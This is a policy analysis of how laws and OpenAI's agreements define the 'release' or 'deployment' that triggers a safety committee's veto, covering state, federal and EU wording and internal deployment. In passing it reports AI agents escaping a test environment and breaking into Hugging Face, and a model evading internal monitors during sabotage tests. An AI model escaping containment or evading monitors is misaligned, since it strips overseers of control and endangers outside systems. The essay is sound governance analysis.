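# Defining the release event that triggers a safety committee's authority over AI models

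## Safety committees and the event that gives them a say

A safety committee is a body inside an AI developer, or attached to one, that reviews the developer's models and can delay or block them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has the best-known example. A legislature that wanted every large developer to have such a committee would need to list the actions that require the committee's approval. The legal description of those actions is the trigger, and any particular action that fits the description is a release event. People usually start using a model well before the single day of public launch that the word "release" suggests, and the developer keeps changing the model afterwards, so the law's drafters have several possible dates to choose from.

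### From training to launch, and after

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. In training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for good answers and completed tasks. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

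OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Testing starts in the research stage, when the model may be less finished than the one customers eventually get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published a month earlier, notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. For some tests, the developer wants a version that almost never refuses a request, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

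Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff use the model for real work, such as writing code. After that, the developer often runs a limited preview, which gives selected outsiders early access. In one recent case, described in *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The public launch followed on July 9, 2026.

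Previews and launches of this kind normally provide hosted access, meaning that the model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. Users reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor the traffic, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With open-weight publication, where anyone can download the model's weights, the developer loses these controls because nobody can recall the copies.

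A model can change after launch. The developer may fine-tune it, by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour or teach it a speciality, and may let customers do the same. The developer may also distil it, by training a smaller model to imitate it. These derived models can arrive quickly. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, that advances in reasoning now let it deploy better models more often, because they can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

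A model's safeguards are the measures that keep people from misusing it and keep it from doing harm by itself. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report, sorts current practice against misuse into five types: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the finished model to behave safely, monitoring use, controlling who gets access, and evaluating the model before deployment. Monitoring and access control depend on the developer running the model. The same weights can therefore be fairly safe behind an API and much less safe as a download, so a committee that approved them in one setting has not really assessed their safety in the other.

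### What a veto attaches to

A release veto is the power to keep the developer from taking a listed action. It comes in two strengths, which people often confuse. Under a sign-off rule, the developer needs the committee's approval before acting. Under a power to halt, the developer may proceed unless the committee intervenes, so the committee has to learn of the action in time. The difference is large for a panel of outside directors who meet only occasionally.

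A safety committee can veto only the decisions that the definition of the event covers. Suppose a committee has absolute authority over "release", and "release" means public launch. The company can then run the model internally for half a year and give it to fifty large customers without asking the committee. By the time the committee votes, the model has already had time to cause harm, and the company has customers it doesn't want to disappoint. Better committee members would not help much, because they would never get to review the earlier decisions.

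A trigger has four elements: which model, which act, which recipient, and at what moment sign-off is due.

The model element specifies whether the rule applies to everything the developer builds or only to covered models, meaning those powerful enough for the law to apply to them. It must also specify whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model. The act is what someone does with the model, such as using, offering, selling, publishing or modifying it. The recipient is whoever gets access to the model, which could be the developer's own engineers, a few partners or the public.

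"Before release" doesn't pin down when a safety committee's authority begins, which is easy to overlook. It could mean a month before or an hour before. The authority could also begin much earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to look that early, warning that risks now emerge during development. A committee whose authority starts at launch comes late to such risks, however carefully the rest of the rule is drafted.

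How a statute defines the recipient of a model can change when a safety committee first reviews it. Suppose a statute requires the committee's sign-off before a developer "makes a covered model available to the general public". The developer finishes training a model in March, lets its engineers use it from April, gives twenty partner firms API access in May, and launches it publicly in July. Under this wording, the developer doesn't need sign-off until the July launch. If the statute said "any person outside the developer" instead of "the general public", the developer would need sign-off before giving the partner firms access in May. If it said "any person, including the developer's staff", the developer would need sign-off before its engineers began using the model in April.

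Changes to the other elements can also affect the committee's authority. If the act in the original wording were changed to "publishes the weights of", the committee would never see this model. If the moment were changed to "within thirty days after", the committee would read about the model only after launch, when it could at most recall it. Whether the committee hears about the September version depends on what counts as a model.

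### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee was only advisory at first. When the board created it in May 2024, OpenAI announced that it would make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier shared another reviewing body, the Deployment Safety Board. The committee gained power over launches that September. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Zico Kolter, director of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became its chair.

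In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were involved because they oversee charities, and both made the safety committee one of their conditions for not objecting. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, sets out the committee's role in four paragraphs.

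Under paragraph 8, directors and committee members dealing with safety and security issues may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Paragraph 9 makes the committee a body of the nonprofit. The committee keeps the authorities that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written consent of September 15, 2024, which include overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board but lets him observe all its meetings.

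The veto itself is in paragraph 11. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, including by "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within the risk limits that would normally clear it for launch. Without the power to block such models, the committee could only check whether the company had followed its own rules.

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, secured matching commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release from the following day, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), repeats the phrase about halting releases word for word.

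None of the 28 numbered paragraphs in the California memorandum defines "release" or "deployment", and neither does the Delaware press release. Several statutes define "deploy", as the next section shows, but the parties to the memorandum did not adopt any of those definitions.

Paragraph 11 seems to give little detail on the four elements. It covers "models or AI systems", with no threshold of size or capability, and describes the act only as "release". It specifies no recipient, so one reader could count a preview for twenty partners as a release while another could count only the public launch. It also specifies no moment, and it creates a power to halt without requiring the company to ask the committee first.

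The approval right in paragraph 9 might fill these gaps, since it refers back to development as well as deployment. Read broadly, it could cover training runs and internal use. Its scope depends on the contract and the 2024 written consent, and OpenAI has published neither.

The company's published procedure gives the committee a smaller role. Under the framework that OpenAI issued in April 2025, before the restructuring, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies each deployment in scope and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision on whether to deploy. The committee "can review decisions", and the board may reverse them, but the committee has no stated right to be consulted beforehand.

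The same framework does contain a fairly detailed trigger, which covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. Its examples include every frontier model meant for external deployment, significant AI agents that only staff use, a decision to publish weights, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. But the resulting reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, and the group itself decides whether a model is in scope when this is in doubt. The group therefore controls part of what reaches anyone above it.

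### The powers in use

A few days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed authorities the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether the committee, which then had four members, had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

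Kolter gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said it had asked many other times for more information or data "prior to final review", and that those requests had themselves delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony is decent evidence that the committee's power is real. It also suggests that some kind of final review takes place before a launch, although Kolter hasn't said publicly which launches get one, or whether a preview or an update would.

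The testimony appears in the September assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. Some of their inferences therefore deserve caution, but they are fairly restrained about the committee. They rate OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases because of what Kolter said in court. They only presume compliance on the contractual approval right, because OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract, including whether it is still in place. The company has also never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The group concludes that outsiders do not know what approval rights the committee has in practice. It also found no public evidence of dedicated staff to support the committee's oversight, which is a concern because the committee's part-time directors may have to notice a problem before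 they can halt anything.

Not For Private Gain's main concern is an episode in which OpenAI released nothing. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Not For Private Gain lists the decisions OpenAI's staff made along the way. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. It is unknown whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

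None of those decisions concerned a release on an ordinary reading of paragraph 11, so the power to halt releases did not cover them. They were well within the committee's remit on a broad reading of paragraph 9, as decisions about the safety of model development. The two paragraphs therefore diverge on the most serious safety failure in OpenAI's recent history, and the contract that might settle the matter is private.

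Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and ties the danger to AI systems that automate AI research. Much of that research would happen inside the developer, possibly with models that no customer has used, so the risk could arise before launch.

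### No statute behind the veto

No AI statute in force appears to give a developer's safety committee a binding veto over a model. OpenAI's committee gets its power from corporate documents, a contract and the agreements with the two states. These have some legal weight, since disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco and neither side can end the memorandum alone, but they bind only OpenAI. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping the committee's power to halt releases. The nonprofit may make other material changes to the committee's authority after giving the Attorney General advance notice, and the memorandum doesn't expressly require consent.

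The main frontier AI laws work differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers duties to publish a risk framework, assess and mitigate severe risks, report on models and report serious incidents. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but the Safety and Security Committee has no vote on that. The committee's only listed task is to oversee material updates to the framework. For details of who decides on deployment, OpenAI refers readers to its 2025 procedure, which gives the chief executive the final decision.

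SB 53 could still give a committee some power indirectly. Not For Private Gain points out that a developer that breaks its own published framework risks penalties under the act. If a company's framework required a committee's sign-off, the state could presumably enforce that requirement, and the company would have to decide what the committee was signing off on. OpenAI has not included this requirement in its framework.

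## How statutes define deployment and release

The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI left "release" undefined. Legislators have been more careful, though they usually define "deploy" instead. No legislature wrote its definition to trigger a committee's veto, but someone drafting such a trigger would probably start by copying one of these definitions, so it matters which actions each one covers.

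### The definition three states share

California's SB 53 came first. It defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party" for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to the text reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. The law calls its covered models frontier models and defines them as general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 computing operations.

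A developer can make a model available without selling it, announcing it or handing over the weights. The term covers both hosted access, such as an app that lets people use the model, and open-weight publication, which lets people download, copy and modify it. The definition sets no minimum number of recipients, so a single customer is enough.

A model counts as deployed only if the recipient is a third party. The developer's own engineers are not third parties, so the definition excludes internal deployment, although large developers have separate duties when they use a model "extensively" inside the company. The definitions leave unclear whether an "affiliate", meaning a company under common control, is a third party. They include the term only for adding up revenue to decide which developers count as large. A developer could therefore give a model to a sister company for commercial use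 and argue that it had not deployed the model.

The definition makes an exception for giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This is sensible, since otherwise a developer would have to publish a report on an unfinished model before outside testers could look at it. But "primary" allows other purposes, and the wording doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The developer's seems more likely, because the phrase describes the act of making the model available. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 illustrates the difficulty, since it served the government's assessment while the partners presumably wanted to use the model.

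The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of "deploy" as California's law. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck found that the two laws are also nearly identical in scope. The main differences are that New York exempts university research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

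Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that adds a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* changes the definition by one word, so that the exception also covers "researching" the model. The third party must be researching the model itself, so the exception would cover a university group studying how the model behaves but not a chemistry lab using it to study molecules. A developer might try to blur this distinction by calling its early access a "research preview."

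In all three states, deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model triggers a duty to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the deployment. The report must include details such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Because developers can publish the report at the same time as they deploy the model, the law doesn't guarantee anyone time to read it and object before deployment.

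New York and Illinois also have an outright prohibition with much broader wording. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Those verbs cover training and internal use as well as launches. The statement, however, is a form listing the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. In New York, a company renews the statement every two years, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Gluck. Legislators could use such broad verbs because the requirements place so little burden on developers.

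These duties apply only to a model's developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. A cloud company could therefore start offering another firm's open-weight model to a million customers without anyone having to file a report. A safety committee would have the same limit, since it can bind only its own company.

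### SB 1047 and any use beyond testing

California's legislature had tried a stronger approach in its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047. The bill described two acts rather than defining "deploy": using a covered model for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to compliance with the law, and making the model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use".

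SB 1047's first trigger does not require a recipient, so it covers use by the developer's own staff. It is also stricter than SB 53, which allows a partner to do some ordinary work with a model it is mainly evaluating. Under SB 1047, an engineer who used the model once to fix an unrelated program would have gone beyond training and evaluation. The exception was for work on "the covered model", which seems to mean the same model. If so, it would not have covered a developer that used its newest model to help build the next one, a notable exclusion given how much AI research now uses AI.

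Under the bill, a developer needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before training began. Before using the model or making it available, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not use or release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm. Within 30 days after first using the model or making it available, the developer had to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance.

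Of these texts, SB 1047 comes closest to attaching a power of veto to a definition, although the developer itself would have judged the risk and the state could only have sued afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, so his veto isn't much evidence against the wording of the trigger.

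### Access "outside the custody of the developer"

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that September. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system commercially without taking part. The compute threshold is again 10^26 operations. To deploy is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" such a system "outside the custody of the developer", and the bill expressly includes open-source releases.

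Custody is a clear test for a download, which puts the weights on somebody else's computer, but a poor one for an API, where the customer gets answers and the model stays in the developer's data centre. If "outside the custody" describes where the system is, hosted access is not deployment and the bill doesn't cover the way most people use the most powerful models. If it describes where the person getting access is, hosted access counts. The sponsors almost certainly meant the broader reading, because they wanted the government to test the leading systems, which are mostly hosted. But the wording is loose enough for a company to dispute, and the minimum fine of $1 million a day would give it a reason to do so.

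The definition also has no exception for evaluation. Under a literal reading, a developer that sent its weights to an independent testing group would be deploying the system. This does little harm here because the bill requires only that the developer participate and give the department what it asks for, not that the system pass. The same omission would be a nuisance in a rule that required a committee's sign-off, because the committee would have to approve a model before outsiders could produce the test results it needed to decide.

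### Events that happen once and events that recur

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes its terms from product-safety law. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means the *first* making available. The act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) give APIs and direct downloads as examples of ways to place a model on the market.

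"Putting into service" applies only to systems, meaning finished applications as opposed to the models inside them. It means supplying a system for first use to the organisation that will use it, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. (The act calls the using organisation the "deployer", which is nearly the reverse of the American usage.)

Including the word "first" in a statute's trigger changes how many events the committee must review. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which gives twenty partners API access in May and launches publicly in July, also publishes the weights in October. If the trigger is the first making available, the only event is in May, assuming the partner preview counts. The July launch and the October publication are later supplies of a model that is already on the market. If the trigger is "make available", all three releases are events,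 and on a literal reading, every new customer account is too. With ten million users, the committee would have to give ten million approvals. No drafter intends this, so a recurring trigger needs a further rule about which repetitions count.

If a trigger applies only once, the developer can choose which event the committee reviews. The developer can get approval for a small, closely monitored preview and later release the weights without asking again. The monitoring the committee relied on would then not cover anyone who downloaded the weights. The EU phrase "placing on the market" works better for the physical goods it was written for, because product law applies it to each individual item. A factory places each kettle it sells on the market separately, but a hosted model has no separate items to count.

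The EU AI Act ties some duties and powers to events other than a model's first supply. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the act's threshold for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will, whether or not the model is on the market. If the Commission needs to intervene later, it can ask the provider to withdraw or recall the model, or to restrict its "making available", a term that covers every supply and not only the first. SB 1047 made a similar distinction. Its clause on filing a statement included the words "for the first time", but its clause forbidding unreasonable risk did not, so the statement was due after the first use, while the prohibition applied to every use.

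Under the state laws, a developer can "deploy" the same model any number of times, but a report is due only if the model is "new" or substantially modified. A model presumably stops being new once a third party has it. If customers have been using a model since July and the developer publishes the same weights in October, the publication would be a deployment of a model that is neither new nor modified. On a literal reading, the laws would require no further report. A committee whose trigger copied this wording could therefore have no say over publishing the weights, the only step that can't be reversed.

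### Six actions compared

The table applies each definition to six actions. Each of the first four is assumed to be the first thing the developer does with the model after testing. The fine-tuned variant and the incremental update reach customers through an API, after the original model has launched the same way. A limited preview here means that selected companies use the model in their own business and send back comments.

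| Wording | Internal deployment | Limited preview | Public API launch | Open-weight publication | Fine-tuned variant | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois: deploying a new or substantially modified model | Not covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 1047: use beyond testing, or commercial or public availability | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
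| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: access outside the developer's custody | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU: placing on the market | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| EU: making available on the market | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU: putting into service | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |

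Open-weight publication is the only event that nearly all the statutory definitions cover. "Putting into service" is the exception, because a file of weights alone is a model and not yet a system.

The "primary purpose" test makes it unclear how the state laws treat limited previews. A partner that splits its time between testing the model for faults and using it to answer customers fits both the rule and the exception. The AI Act raises a similar difficulty because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but a preview can be both testing and commercial supply. SB 1047 does not have this problem because its clause on commercial availability has no exception for outside evaluation. In the Senate bill, every unclear cell for hosted access results from the word "custody".

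The European cells for internal deployment depend on how far the act applies to a company's use of its own models, which is disputed. The recitals treat a model as placed on the market in some cases where the provider builds it into a system for its own use, but they exempt some purely internal processes. The definition of "putting into service" explicitly includes own use, but only of a system with an intended purpose, so a new model that a lab's researchers try out on whatever they are working on may not qualify. The term is also hard to apply to an API because it covers systems, and an API more often gives customers a model to build on than a finished application.

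The last two columns are mostly about whether a changed model counts as a new one. Under the state laws, that depends on whether the change is substantial, and the developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides this. In Europe, Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model that its provider develops further as the same model, so an ordinary update is not a new placing on the market. A version that someone else has heavily fine-tuned can be a new model, which is why that cell is unclear. Supplying the updated model or the fine-tuned version is still "making available".

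SB 1047 covered a model's "derivatives", but its list of them omits cheaply fine-tuned copies, apparently by mistake. The list includes unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The legislature probably meant to include the cheaper ones, and a court might have treated them as the original model anyway, but a company could have plausibly argued that they weren't covered.

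### When the same words carry a veto

Most of this wording is meant to make companies disclose information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Prohibitions have done badly so far. The one in SB 1047 ended with the governor's veto. New York's law originally banned deployments that pose risks of critical harm, but the amended text does not. The summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still describes the ban. Legislators therefore settled on the surviving definition of "deploy" for reporting, and it may not work for stricter requirements.

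If a developer wrongly believes that a preview counts as deployment, it publishes a report a few weeks early. This does little harm, because New York's act accepts the system card that developers usually publish anyway. If it wrongly believes that the preview doesn't count, the public gets the report late and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Both mistakes do much more harm when equally unclear wording determines whether a safety committee must sign off. If the sign-off rule wrongly leaves an action out, an unreviewed model is in use, permanently so if the action was publishing weights. A late veto may then be useless, whereas a late report still has some value. If the rule wrongly includes an action, partners who would have found faults in the model must wait for the committee to meet, and those faults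 remain undiscovered in the meantime.

If a committee can veto access, the developer also has to know before access begins whether it needs approval. "Primary purpose" is a bad test for this because the purpose can change. Suppose a partner gets access in May purely to evaluate the model and by June is running its help desk on it. The developer can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing when the purpose changes, but under a sign-off rule the violation has already happened, possibly without anyone at the developer noticing. SB 1047's "exclusively" is easier to apply, because the developer only needs to ask whether there is any other purpose, but the committee would have to review far more cases. A drafter could keep the exception and make it checkable, for instance by limiting it to testers under a contract that forbids production use.

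Developer discretion is also a bigger problem for sign-off than for reporting. Under the state laws, large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and outsiders can at least read the explanation and complain. If the same arrangement governed sign-off, management would set the limits of the committee's authority over management.

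Companies would have more reason to dispute coverage under a veto than they do today. Few would hire lawyers to avoid publishing a document they had mostly written already, but many more would do so to avoid a delay of several weeks while a competitor launched. They could base a dispute on any unclear cell in the table, and they would usually win by default, because their own staff would decide whether to send the matter to the committee.

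A newer federal bill shows how legislators write when they do want the power to stop something. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four colleagues from both parties, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. For transparency reports, the bill uses California's definition of "deploy" almost unchanged. But it closes the gap over published weights, because releasing them can count as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. It also treats some secret previews as deployments, and lets a developer with security-related confidentiality obligations send its report to the government and publish it later.

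The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so the power to stop a model would not depend on the term "deploy". Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. The Secretary could suspend or restrict all six actions in the table.

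That breadth comes with many procedural requirements. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has the burden of proof and must decide within 30 days. A final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on new findings, and the developer can challenge it in court. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

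An emergency order also names the model and describes what the developer must stop doing, so the developer doesn't have to work out from a general definition whether it is covered. A committee with the power to halt could work the same way and would need only a loosely defined trigger, as long as it was informed in time. Under a sign-off rule, however, the developer has to recognise the release event from the statute's wording alone, before the committee has said anything.

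The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in certain areas, including verification "by a person other than its developer", which covers any requirement to obtain approval before a model's release. A state law requiring sign-off from an outside body would probably fall within that ban, but one requiring it from a committee of the developer's own directors might not. OpenAI's committee would be a difficult case because it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company.

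## Use inside the developer

The state laws' definition of "deploy" excludes use by a developer's own staff, so a legislature that wants a safety committee to approve internal deployment has to define it separately. Internal deployment is harder to define than a launch, which has a date and an announcement, because it can begin when one engineer connects a tool to a new set of weights.

### What counts as internal deployment

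*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system has to be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building the system. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) adds that the restriction to staff can be temporary or permanent. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and a developer could also keep a model internal permanently.

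Training, testing and research also involve running a model inside the company. One way to distinguish them from internal deployment is by what happens to the model's output. In training, the developer uses the output to adjust the model. In testing, people or programs grade the output and have no further use for it. In research on a model, the output is data about how the model behaves. In internal deployment, somebody relies on the output for another purpose. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug, grades the fix and deletes it is testing the model, but if she puts the fix into the company's software, that is internal deployment.

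The same task can be both a test and a use of the model, since a good way to test a coding model is to give it real work. Kwon and Casper accept that no clear line separates the two. A drafter would have to count mixed cases as use, because developers could otherwise describe almost anything as a test.

The word "exclusively" also causes problems. Suppose all of a developer's staff use a model, and the developer lets one outside firm evaluate it. The model is no longer exclusive to the developer, so it doesn't count as internally deployed. The state laws exempt access given mainly for evaluation, so it doesn't count as deployed either. Pistillo notes that some definitions avoid this by allowing for a few outside experts. Launching a model also ends its internal deployment in the exclusive sense, even though staff may keep using it with permissions that no customer has.

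*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops exclusivity for this kind of reason. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model carries out "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These include machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and safety research. The definition covers a public model that writes the developer's training code but not an unreleased one that only drafts advertisements. This seems the better line for a committee worried about sabotage or about AI research moving faster than its supervisors can follow. It would miss some ordinary dangers, such as an unreleased model in the sales department with access to customers' data.

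### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer gives a new coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to ten researchers in April and to all 3,000 staff in June. If the researchers add code it writes to the company's software, internal deployment begins in April. A rule that covers only large-scale use might not apply until June.

But the number of users is a poor measure of how much work the model does. If each of the ten researchers in April runs 200 copies around the clock, the copies work a total of 48,000 hours a day. If each of the 3,000 staff in June runs one copy for an hour a day, the total is 3,000 hours. Measured in hours worked, the April deployment is then 16 times the size of the June one.

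Real roll-outs can be even less tidy. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of the model (copies saved partway through training) for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Training, testing and use overlapped, and no single day stands out as the start of deployment.

A model that helps train its successor is harder to classify. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. The supervising models were doing work rather than being trained, because OpenAI relied on their judgements to shape a product. A committee should probably treat this supervision as internal deployment of those models, since a fault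 in one of them could pass into the next model and be hard to trace by the time of launch.

In reinforcement learning, a model's own outputs routinely shape its later versions. A rule that treated this as a trigger would require sign-off for nearly every such training run. The drafter could limit the rule to training another model, but would then have to define when a later version becomes another model.

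In the last case, staff connect an evaluation to the internet by mistake. Nobody has decided to deploy the model, but it can now affect outsiders much as a deployed model could. A sign-off rule does not help at the moment of the mistake, because staff do not know they need approval. The drafter could instead exempt a test only while the model cannot reach systems outside the test environment. The developer would then be in breach as soon as the connection went live, whether or not it knew, and so would have a reason to check beforehand. The committee could approve a standard type of test environment once and leave individual tests to staff.

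### The argument for requiring sign-off

People who want oversight of internal deployment often point out that internal models can have fewer safeguards. Developers train the public version to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it, but staff may get a "helpful-only" version, which tries to comply with any request. One objection is that researchers need helpful-only versions for some tests, so requiring a committee to approve each one could slow down safety work as well as other work.

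The premise is also less true than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools and alerts people who can stop it. OpenAI based its monitoring of customers' use of Astra on this system. Staff may therefore get fewer refusals than customers do, but under monitoring that is at least as close. But in OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

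Internal models also tend to have wider permissions. As Kwon and Casper point out, a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research system might read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. An employee could deliberately misuse this access, or accidentally give the model a harmful goal through a badly written instruction.

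Opponents can reply that there is no clear moment of deployment at which to require approval. Permissions build up a little at a time, and Kwon and Casper themselves say that a model may move gradually from experiment to something the company depends on. This is a serious objection to a trigger defined only as "internal deployment". It is weaker against a trigger based on particular permissions, because someone grants write access to the training code at a definite time, and the company's systems can record it.

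Developers have also been able to define a point of internal release when they wanted one. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations", which tested whether the model behaved as intended and had to come before internal use. The company then restricted use for a period before making Astra models more widely available to staff as coding agents. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for similar tests before the wide internal deployment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's evaluations don't seem to have delayed the company much. OpenAI says staff had Astra weeks before the launch, and engineers used it to find a fault that was slowing down the company's coding tool in a test environment.

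Outsiders also can't observe an internal model. When a public model misbehaves, customers, journalists and independent researchers notice, whether or not the developer wants them to. Kwon and Casper contrast internal models with nuclear plants, where American regulators have inspectors on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit their protocols before the trials start.

Developers can object that their internal models are trade secrets, and they are partly right, since competitors learn something just from knowing that a new model exists. But the objection applies mainly to disclosure outside the company. A safety committee is inside the company or attached to it, and its members can see confidential material under the same duties as other directors. Secrecy is a serious problem only when a state wants to check that the committee has done its job.

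### Harm before release

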